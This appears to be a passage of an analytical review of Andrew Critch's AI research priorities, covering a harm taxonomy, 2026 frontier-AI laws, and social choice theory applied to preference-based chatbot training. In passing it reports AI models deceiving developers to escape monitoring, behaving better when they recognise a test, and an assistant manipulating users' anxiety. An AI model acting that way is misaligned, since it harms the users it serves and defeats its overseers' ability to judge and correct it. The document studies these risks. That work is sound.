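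By 2023 Critch had become more guarded about GDPR. He and Russell wrote that unless such rules spread more widely, they might determine only where harmful algorithms operate, not whether they do.

### Sorting harms by who is responsible

TASRA sorts the ways AI could harm a whole society according to who made the technology, what they expected and what they intended. It uses a decision tree, so every case falls into one of six types.

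| Type | Who made the technology | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion of responsibility | No single group | In the "flash crash" of 2010, many companies' trading programs interacted and cut the value of the US stock market by over $1 trillion in minutes |
| Bigger than expected | A group that expected little effect on society | Hate speech that a company generated to test its filters leaks onto the internet |
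| Worse than expected | A group that expected a large and mostly good effect | An email assistant learns to make its users anxious because they then accept more of its suggestions |
| Wilful indifference | A group that foresaw harm and went ahead | X-corp keeps a profitable system despite its employees' warnings |
| Criminal weaponization | Criminals who want to do harm | Somebody adapts delivery drones to carry explosives |
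| State weaponization | A state that wants to do harm | Armed drones kill people on a massive scale |

Critch and Tsimerman later described TASRA as a taxonomy of intent, which fits five of its types. The exception is diffusion of responsibility, where there may be no single plan or maker to examine. This type includes the Production Web, and audits of individual companies help least with it. Critch and Russell propose that one or more institutions monitor how algorithms interact across the world and check that people can still shut them down. They suggest requiring companies to report their use of computing much as they report their use of money, and they admit that analysing the reports would require a new discipline.

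### What the law required by late 2026

Critch's claim that almost nothing restricts private AI development is no longer true. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that apply to developers of the largest models.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a rewritten version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The details of both laws below come from AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the statute in a database of AI laws, and the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

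| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Computing used in training | Over 10^25 operations for the strictest duties | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Outside checks | The European Commission can evaluate a model itself | Company describes its use of outside assessors | Company describes its use of outside assessors |
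| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

All three laws use computing as a trigger, which fits Critch's view that controls on data would not be enough. The European Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, protect them from theft and reduce serious risks. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Under certain conditions, its preamble also exempts models that companies use only for internal processes, but it adds that models with "systemic risk" should always be subject to the relevant duties. So it is unclear how far the Act applies to a powerful model that a company keeps for itself.

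The two American laws cover internal use more explicitly. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The plan must explain how the company reviews the risks before using a model extensively inside the company, protects unreleased models from theft, and deals with models that might get around human oversight. The company must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The state keeps these summaries confidential. New York will also bar large developers from developing or operating a frontier model there unless they file a disclosure statement, but the statement covers owners, addresses and contacts, so it is not a safety licence.

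Under the American laws, a company writes its own safety protocol. Unlike the rules for pathogens, these laws require neither a licence based on proven competence nor an outside audit. Their definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. It includes deaths or injuries after a company loses control of a model, and cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring and clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. The worst case in the British security tests of 2026 would probably not have counted, because nobody was hurt and the model's target was an outside software project.

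Mills reports that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest models, and that staff are debating whether to keep future ones for internal use only. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Yet both state laws require a public report on a model's risks only when the company releases it to others. If a company uses its most dangerous model only internally, the public will learn less about that model than about a safer one the company releases.

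CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, had opened an investigation that summer. Axios reported later in October, in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026), that the agency also wanted testimony from executives. The agency is relying on its existing power over unfair or deceptive business practices. It could use this power to expose false statements about safety, but the power is poorly suited to supervising a model that no customer has used.

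### Whether technical methods came first

According to both state laws, the major developers had already voluntarily adopted and published safety plans, but legislation was necessary because not every company reported enough. As Critch predicted, some companies first showed that the demand was practical, and legislators then imposed it on the others.

But the plans rely on tests of what models can do and on internal procedures, which are mostly not the methods Critch recommended. These methods resemble Holtman's paper trails more than research on accountability or interpretability. None of these laws' duties for the largest models requires a company to explain a model's internal reasoning.

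Legislators' cuts to AI safety bills also look more like the result of political bargaining than of a lack of technology. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* notes that the final RAISE Act left out third-party audits, although AI companies already used outside evaluators. An analysis for the California Legislature lists similar changes to SB 53, including lowering the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and keeping internal risk assessments from the public. These changes partly support Filan's warning about leniency towards established companies, but the laws are not stricter for newcomers, since the largest developers have the heaviest duties.

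Critch worries most about harm that builds up slowly as many companies' AI systems interact, and the laws do less about this than about other dangers. California and New York define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a "single incident" involving a frontier model. Gradual harm would not meet that definition, and it could occur even if every company followed its own plan.

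## Computational social choice as a way to govern many AI systems

Critch wants algorithms to do part of the governing, to limit the gradual harm that many interacting AI systems could do. Someone would have to tell those algorithms what people want as a group, even though people disagree. Computational social choice deals with this problem, and Critch rated its helpfulness 7 out of 10. He uses the term broadly to include mechanism design, the study of rules that still work when everyone pursues their own interest.

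### An election with five voters

Suppose five people must choose one of three policies for an AI system they share. Three of them rank the policies A, B, C, from best to worst, and the other two rank them B, C, A. In head-to-head votes, A beats both B and C by three votes to two. Under the Borda count, each voter gives two points to their favourite policy, one to the next and none to the last, so B wins with 7 points, ahead of A with 6 and C with 2. Both rules are reasonable, but they produce different winners because head-to-head votes count only how many people prefer one policy to another, while the Borda count also reflects that two people put A last.

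A's three supporters can still get their way under the Borda count if they pretend to like B least and report A, C, B.

| Policy | Points from honest ballots | Points if A's supporters report A, C, B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 |
| B | 7 | 4 |
| C | 2 | 5 |

The group's order of A and B has flipped because three ballots placed C differently, even though no ballot changed its order of A and B. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that with three or more options, only a dictatorship can avoid this defect while also respecting unanimous preferences and giving a consistent ranking for every possible set of ballots. In a dictatorship, the group's ranking always follows one person's. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved a similar result about lying. If at least three options can win and the rule picks a single winner without using chance, either one voter decides everything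 or somebody will sometimes do better by misreporting their preferences.

Majority votes between pairs of options don't solve the problem either. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, gives the classic case of three voters who rank the options A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so every option loses to another. Voting can still be worthwhile, but someone has to decide which defects to accept.

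### The alignment revolution

Critch supports his score with a five-step forecast. It begins when companies can build very powerful AI that individual users can align with their own wishes. The companies will feel strong pressure to sell it, because sales bring in money and information, hoarding it looks antisocial, and politicians will be happier if technical elites share it. The technology will therefore spread widely, which Critch calls the "alignment revolution". Unless people work very hard to keep society understandable, it will then become too complex for them to follow, and they will struggle to hold the world economy accountable for their happiness and survival.

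Events will also move too fast for humans to monitor, so an "algorithmic government" will have to govern an "algorithmic society". The computer scientists who design this government will need to learn from existing law, which Critch considers much better than the replacements many of them naively propose. He thinks social choice is the most mature part of computer science for this purpose.

Critch admits he could be wrong about wide distribution. He also accepts that people could in principle agree to slow down, but he doubts that current legal norms could keep such an economy stable. The first two steps look partly right, since companies already sell powerful AI to the public. But they may keep their strongest future models for internal use, and aligning even one system is still difficult.

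The weakest connection is between algorithmic government and social choice. An algorithm that monitors thousands of automated companies for dangerous pollution needs data, legal authority and a definition of "dangerous", and a good voting rule would help only with the definition.

### The algorithmic social contract

Critch hopes that social choice research will improve what he calls the algorithmic social contract, meaning the broadly agreed principles, if any, that algorithms are expected to obey in relation to human society. He considered writing an article about it in 2018 but found that Iyad Rahwan, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had already made the case.

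*Society-in-the-Loop* (Rahwan, 2017) contrasts an autopilot with an algorithm that steers millions of cars. A pilot can supervise the autopilot on everyone's behalf because everyone aboard wants to land safely. The car algorithm has no goal that everyone shares, since protecting passengers may put pedestrians at greater risk. Society therefore has to agree on which trade-offs to make, who benefits, and who bears the burdens.

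To reach and keep such an agreement, people must state their values, negotiate over them and check that algorithms comply. Rahwan and his colleagues had collected over 30 million answers to dilemmas about driverless cars. Rahwan suggests social choice as one way to negotiate. Another is to ask what people would accept if they didn't know whether they would be passengers or pedestrians, which leads to rules that make the worst outcome as mild as possible. He proposes checking compliance with auditors and "oversight programs" that monitor other algorithms in real use, because a system might recognise a test and behave better during it. The oversight programs are the closest of these ideas to Critch's algorithmic government, but they depend more on auditing than on voting.

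Critch gives research on fairness in machine learning 6 out of 10 for related reasons. It trains researchers to put into code a value that serves a whole society, and he hopes it will work against the concentration of power. He also argues that it is unfair to put all of humanity at risk without giving everyone a say. Giving everyone a say requires social choice, because somebody must combine the views of billions of people. Social choice in turn depends on ideas about fairness, because a rule that pleases most people can badly neglect a minority.

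William_S suggested that AI able to capture what people would want on reflection could help solve many of these problems, although people would still need enough theory to check its solutions. Critch thinks leaving the questions to future AI systems is "a terrible idea", because it would weaken people's ability to judge whether the answers are reasonable. Someone who had never compared voting rules might accept policy B without realising that a majority preferred A. Baum adds that designers cannot hand over the whole task, because somebody has to decide whose answers will count before an AI system can ask people how to combine their views. Women in the United States, for example, first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them.

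### Could existing institutions do the job?

Christiano did not see why aligned AI would need a new kind of government. In his view, firms and governments could use it as individuals do, and systems representing individuals could take part in markets and democracies. He thought improving institutions was one of the best things anyone could do, and he wanted AI to get better at tasks that help guide society. But neither kind of work seemed to him much like computational social choice, and he doubted that computer scientists were the best people to do either.

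Critch replied that giving everyone a more powerful assistant does not automatically make society healthier. He said an AI system should also fit into society, which requires a suitable structure as well as a suitable goal. It should be transparent, and people should be able to see that it is beneficial and fair. Otherwise they will fight over what it is doing, and the political instability will add to the risk of extinction. Critch granted that an extremely well-aligned system might rebuild itself with these features because its users needed them. He preferred to build them in from the start, and thought this was necessary to reduce existential risk below about 3% or 1%.

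This explains why serving individual users may not be enough, but it supports interpretability and accountability research more than social choice. People can see that a decision is fair only if they can understand how the system made it, whichever voting rule it uses. Critch did not identify a failure of existing institutions that better voting rules would fix.

Kosoy argued for the field more directly. She thought the most natural way to make AI benefit everyone was a "direct democracy" system that collects and combines everyone's wishes. Using a system built for one user instead would be risky, because anyone who hijacked its interface would gain enormous power. Somebody would also have to work out by hand which instructions fairly represented the group, and a powerful system could amplify any mistake. A democratic system would need good theories of preference aggregation and mechanism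 design, an interface that is easy to use and hard to hack, and politicians willing to adopt it.

Christiano considered this a fairly unlikely route to a good future. He thought that even if the state controlled AI systems aligned with it, replacing the state with a procedure run by AI was unlikely and probably undesirable. His objection is much weaker against modest uses, such as helping a legislature compare proposals, because the legislature could still reject the result.

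### Whose views count

Seth Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, argues that designers who let an AI system follow society's views still have to make ethical choices themselves. They must decide whose views count (standing), how to measure those views, and how to combine them. Social choice theory has traditionally focused on the last of these.

Excluding children under 15, for instance, leaves out about a quarter of humanity. Future generations could vastly outnumber the living, but nobody can consult them. If AI systems have standing, they could outvote humanity because they are easy to copy. How people's values are measured can matter just as much as whose values are counted. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how heavily people discount the future. The yearly rates ranged from −6%, which values later benefits more than present ones, to infinity, which gives later benefits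 no value. Depending on the method, an AI system could conclude that people care a great deal about the future or not at all.

Seth Baum's follow-up, *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, considers people who try to change the values that an AI system will combine. They could even change the population, through fertility policy or genocide. Honest voting would not prevent this. *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, by Kevin Baum and Slavkovik (2025), takes a similar view of the underlying problem, arguing that combining people's opinions only moves the moral choices elsewhere, often where they are harder to see.

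In his post, Critch had recommended Seth Baum's article as a warning against treating social choice as a complete solution. He and Baum differ mainly in emphasis. Baum wants attention to shift from social choice to the decisions around it, but the method of combining views matters even when those decisions are settled. In the election above, everyone agrees on who the five voters are and what they prefer, and the result still depends on the voting rule.

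A public trial in 2023 shows how these decisions arise in practice. It was one of the "alignment assemblies" that the Collective Intelligence Project runs to gather public input on AI, which are mentioned in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026). The Project and Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, and Anthropic then trained a version of Claude on the rules that had broad support. In tests, this model showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's own rules and was about as capable. But the organisers had decided that only Americans would take part, that they would vote on short statements, and that a rule needed support from groups with different opinions. The public influenced one model's rules but gained no continuing power over the company.

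### Training on human feedback is already a vote

Most chatbot companies combine people's preferences without holding an explicit vote. They show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and fit a score to each answer so that the scores predict people's choices. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the gap between two scores into the probability that a person prefers one answer to the other. The companies then train the chatbot to give high-scoring answers.

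This formula does not represent disagreement separately. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) show in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that when people disagree, the best-fitting scores rank the answers by Borda score, which is an answer's average win rate against the alternatives. At the best fit, each answer's predicted average win rate equals its real one. Raising an answer's score raises its predicted win rate against every alternative, so the answers with the highest real win rates must have the highest scores. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a scoring model that can give each answer any score. The paper traces the mathematics to Ernst Zermelo and credits Siththaranjan and colleagues with restating it for chatbot training.

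If the five voters are people judging three answers, A, B and C, then B wins 70% of its comparisons, A 60% and C 20%. Training will therefore favour B, although three of the five people prefer A to either alternative. But many companies first replace each split vote with the majority's choice, which looks like routine data cleaning but changes the voting rule, so that training favours A.

Halpern and colleagues also warn about near-duplicate answers. All five voters put C directly below B, as they might if C were a clumsier version of B. Without C, A beats B by three votes to two, but adding C makes B the Borda winner. Producing many versions of one answer can therefore change what a chatbot learns. Borda scores can also favour bland answers that few people strongly dislike.

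How much worse off could people be? Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this with "distortion", the highest average satisfaction possible divided by what a training method achieves, in the worst case. They rate each person's satisfaction with an answer from 0 to 1 and assume that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, with a number β for how reliably they pick the answer they like more. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

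β/2 × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β).

When β is 5, a person picks an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 more than 99% of the time, and the limit is about 2.5, so people could get less than half the satisfaction available, even with unlimited data. Some loss is unavoidable because a comparison shows which answer someone prefers but little about how strongly they prefer it. If a small group cares a great deal about an answer that everyone else mildly dislikes, the comparisons can still look evenly split.

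Standard training can do worse than this limit. In practice companies keep a chatbot close to its original version, and under that constraint the worst-case distortion of standard training can grow exponentially with β. Another method, Nash learning from human feedback, looks for a mixture of answers that no permitted alternative would beat in more than half of comparisons. Its worst-case distortion exactly matches the limit. In the five-voter example, it would choose A if every answer were permitted.

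These are worst cases for a single prompt, and typical losses may be much smaller. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people to compare Nash learning with a method that can treat groups differently. For the worst-served of six overlapping groups, distortion averaged 1.28 under Nash learning and 1.08 under their method. Nash learning raised average satisfaction, but for its worst-served group it did worse than choosing almost at random, which would have scored 1.12.

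Brodkey and colleagues prove that their method gives every chosen group the best possible worst-case guarantee, even when the groups overlap. But they had to choose the groups, which raises Baum's question of standing again. Their approach also works only when different people can have different results, such as different coffees. It doesn't work for limits on the pollution that AI companies cause, because everyone has to live under the same limits.

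Other researchers study decisions that one person cannot make alone. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) reduces maximising total welfare to a standard optimisation problem, under certain assumptions, and applies this method to people's preferences about kidney allocation and food charity. This work fits a programme that Vincent Conitzer and colleagues proposed in 2024. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) summarises their argument that, because disagreement will persist, developers should choose a principled way to combine people's feedback instead of looking for one true preference. The data are often inadequate for this. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that a model trained on the judgements of an unrepresentative group of contractors does not follow society's preferences.

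### One model or many systems

Nearly all of this research combines many people's views for one model rather than governing many interacting systems. That fits Critch's label for the field, multi/single, but falls well short of the algorithmic government he says the field is needed for. Bachmann and colleagues go further than most by seeking public input at every stage of building an AI system, including the decision whether to build it. But they treat each system separately and do not propose particular institutions.

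How much this gap matters depends on how many powerful systems there will be. Kosoy argued that if one system dominates, it must be democratic by design or have very secure controls on who can use it. If there are many powerful systems, but far fewer systems than people, governments may have to force the systems' owners to share control. If personal systems together are at least as powerful as those of companies and governments, people don't need to combine their preferences in one system, but their systems must be good at cooperating. Current social choice research is most useful when one system dominates, which is not the future Critch considers most likely.

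To close the gap, Sammy Martin, who was researching the subject, suggested studying how AI agents trained by reward behave in social dilemmas and using social choice to design voting rules that help them cooperate. Such experiments might show that AI systems coordinate in harmful ways that people do not, and that a particular regulation would prevent it. He also noted that Critch scores multi-agent reinforcement learning far lower than social choice, although research on voting rules for learning agents belongs to both fields. Martin had found only a few papers on such rules in 2020.

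Researchers have since tried voting among agents on a small scale. *Voting Protocols as Coordination Mechanisms for Role-Constrained Multi-Agent Tutoring Systems* (2026) finds that, in two simulated tutoring settings, the voting method often changes which agent's proposal a student receives. *Fair Agents* (2026) recommends social choice for agents that personalise recommendations, because negotiation in ordinary language has drawbacks. One developer can make every agent in systems like these accept the result, but nobody has that power over the rival companies in Critch's Production Web, which could ignore any vote that put them at a disadvantage. Social choice could help governments decide what a treaty should require of them, but enforcing the treaty would be a separate task.

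Critch expected the neglect scores for social choice and fairness each to fall by one point between 2020 and 2030. He was right that social choice would become more popular. Work on combining feedback on a single model may even have progressed faster than he forecast, and the guarantees for overlapping groups are an advance in fairness too. But existential safety also requires progress on governing many systems at once, and in that area his forecast neglect score of 4 for social choice looks too optimistic.
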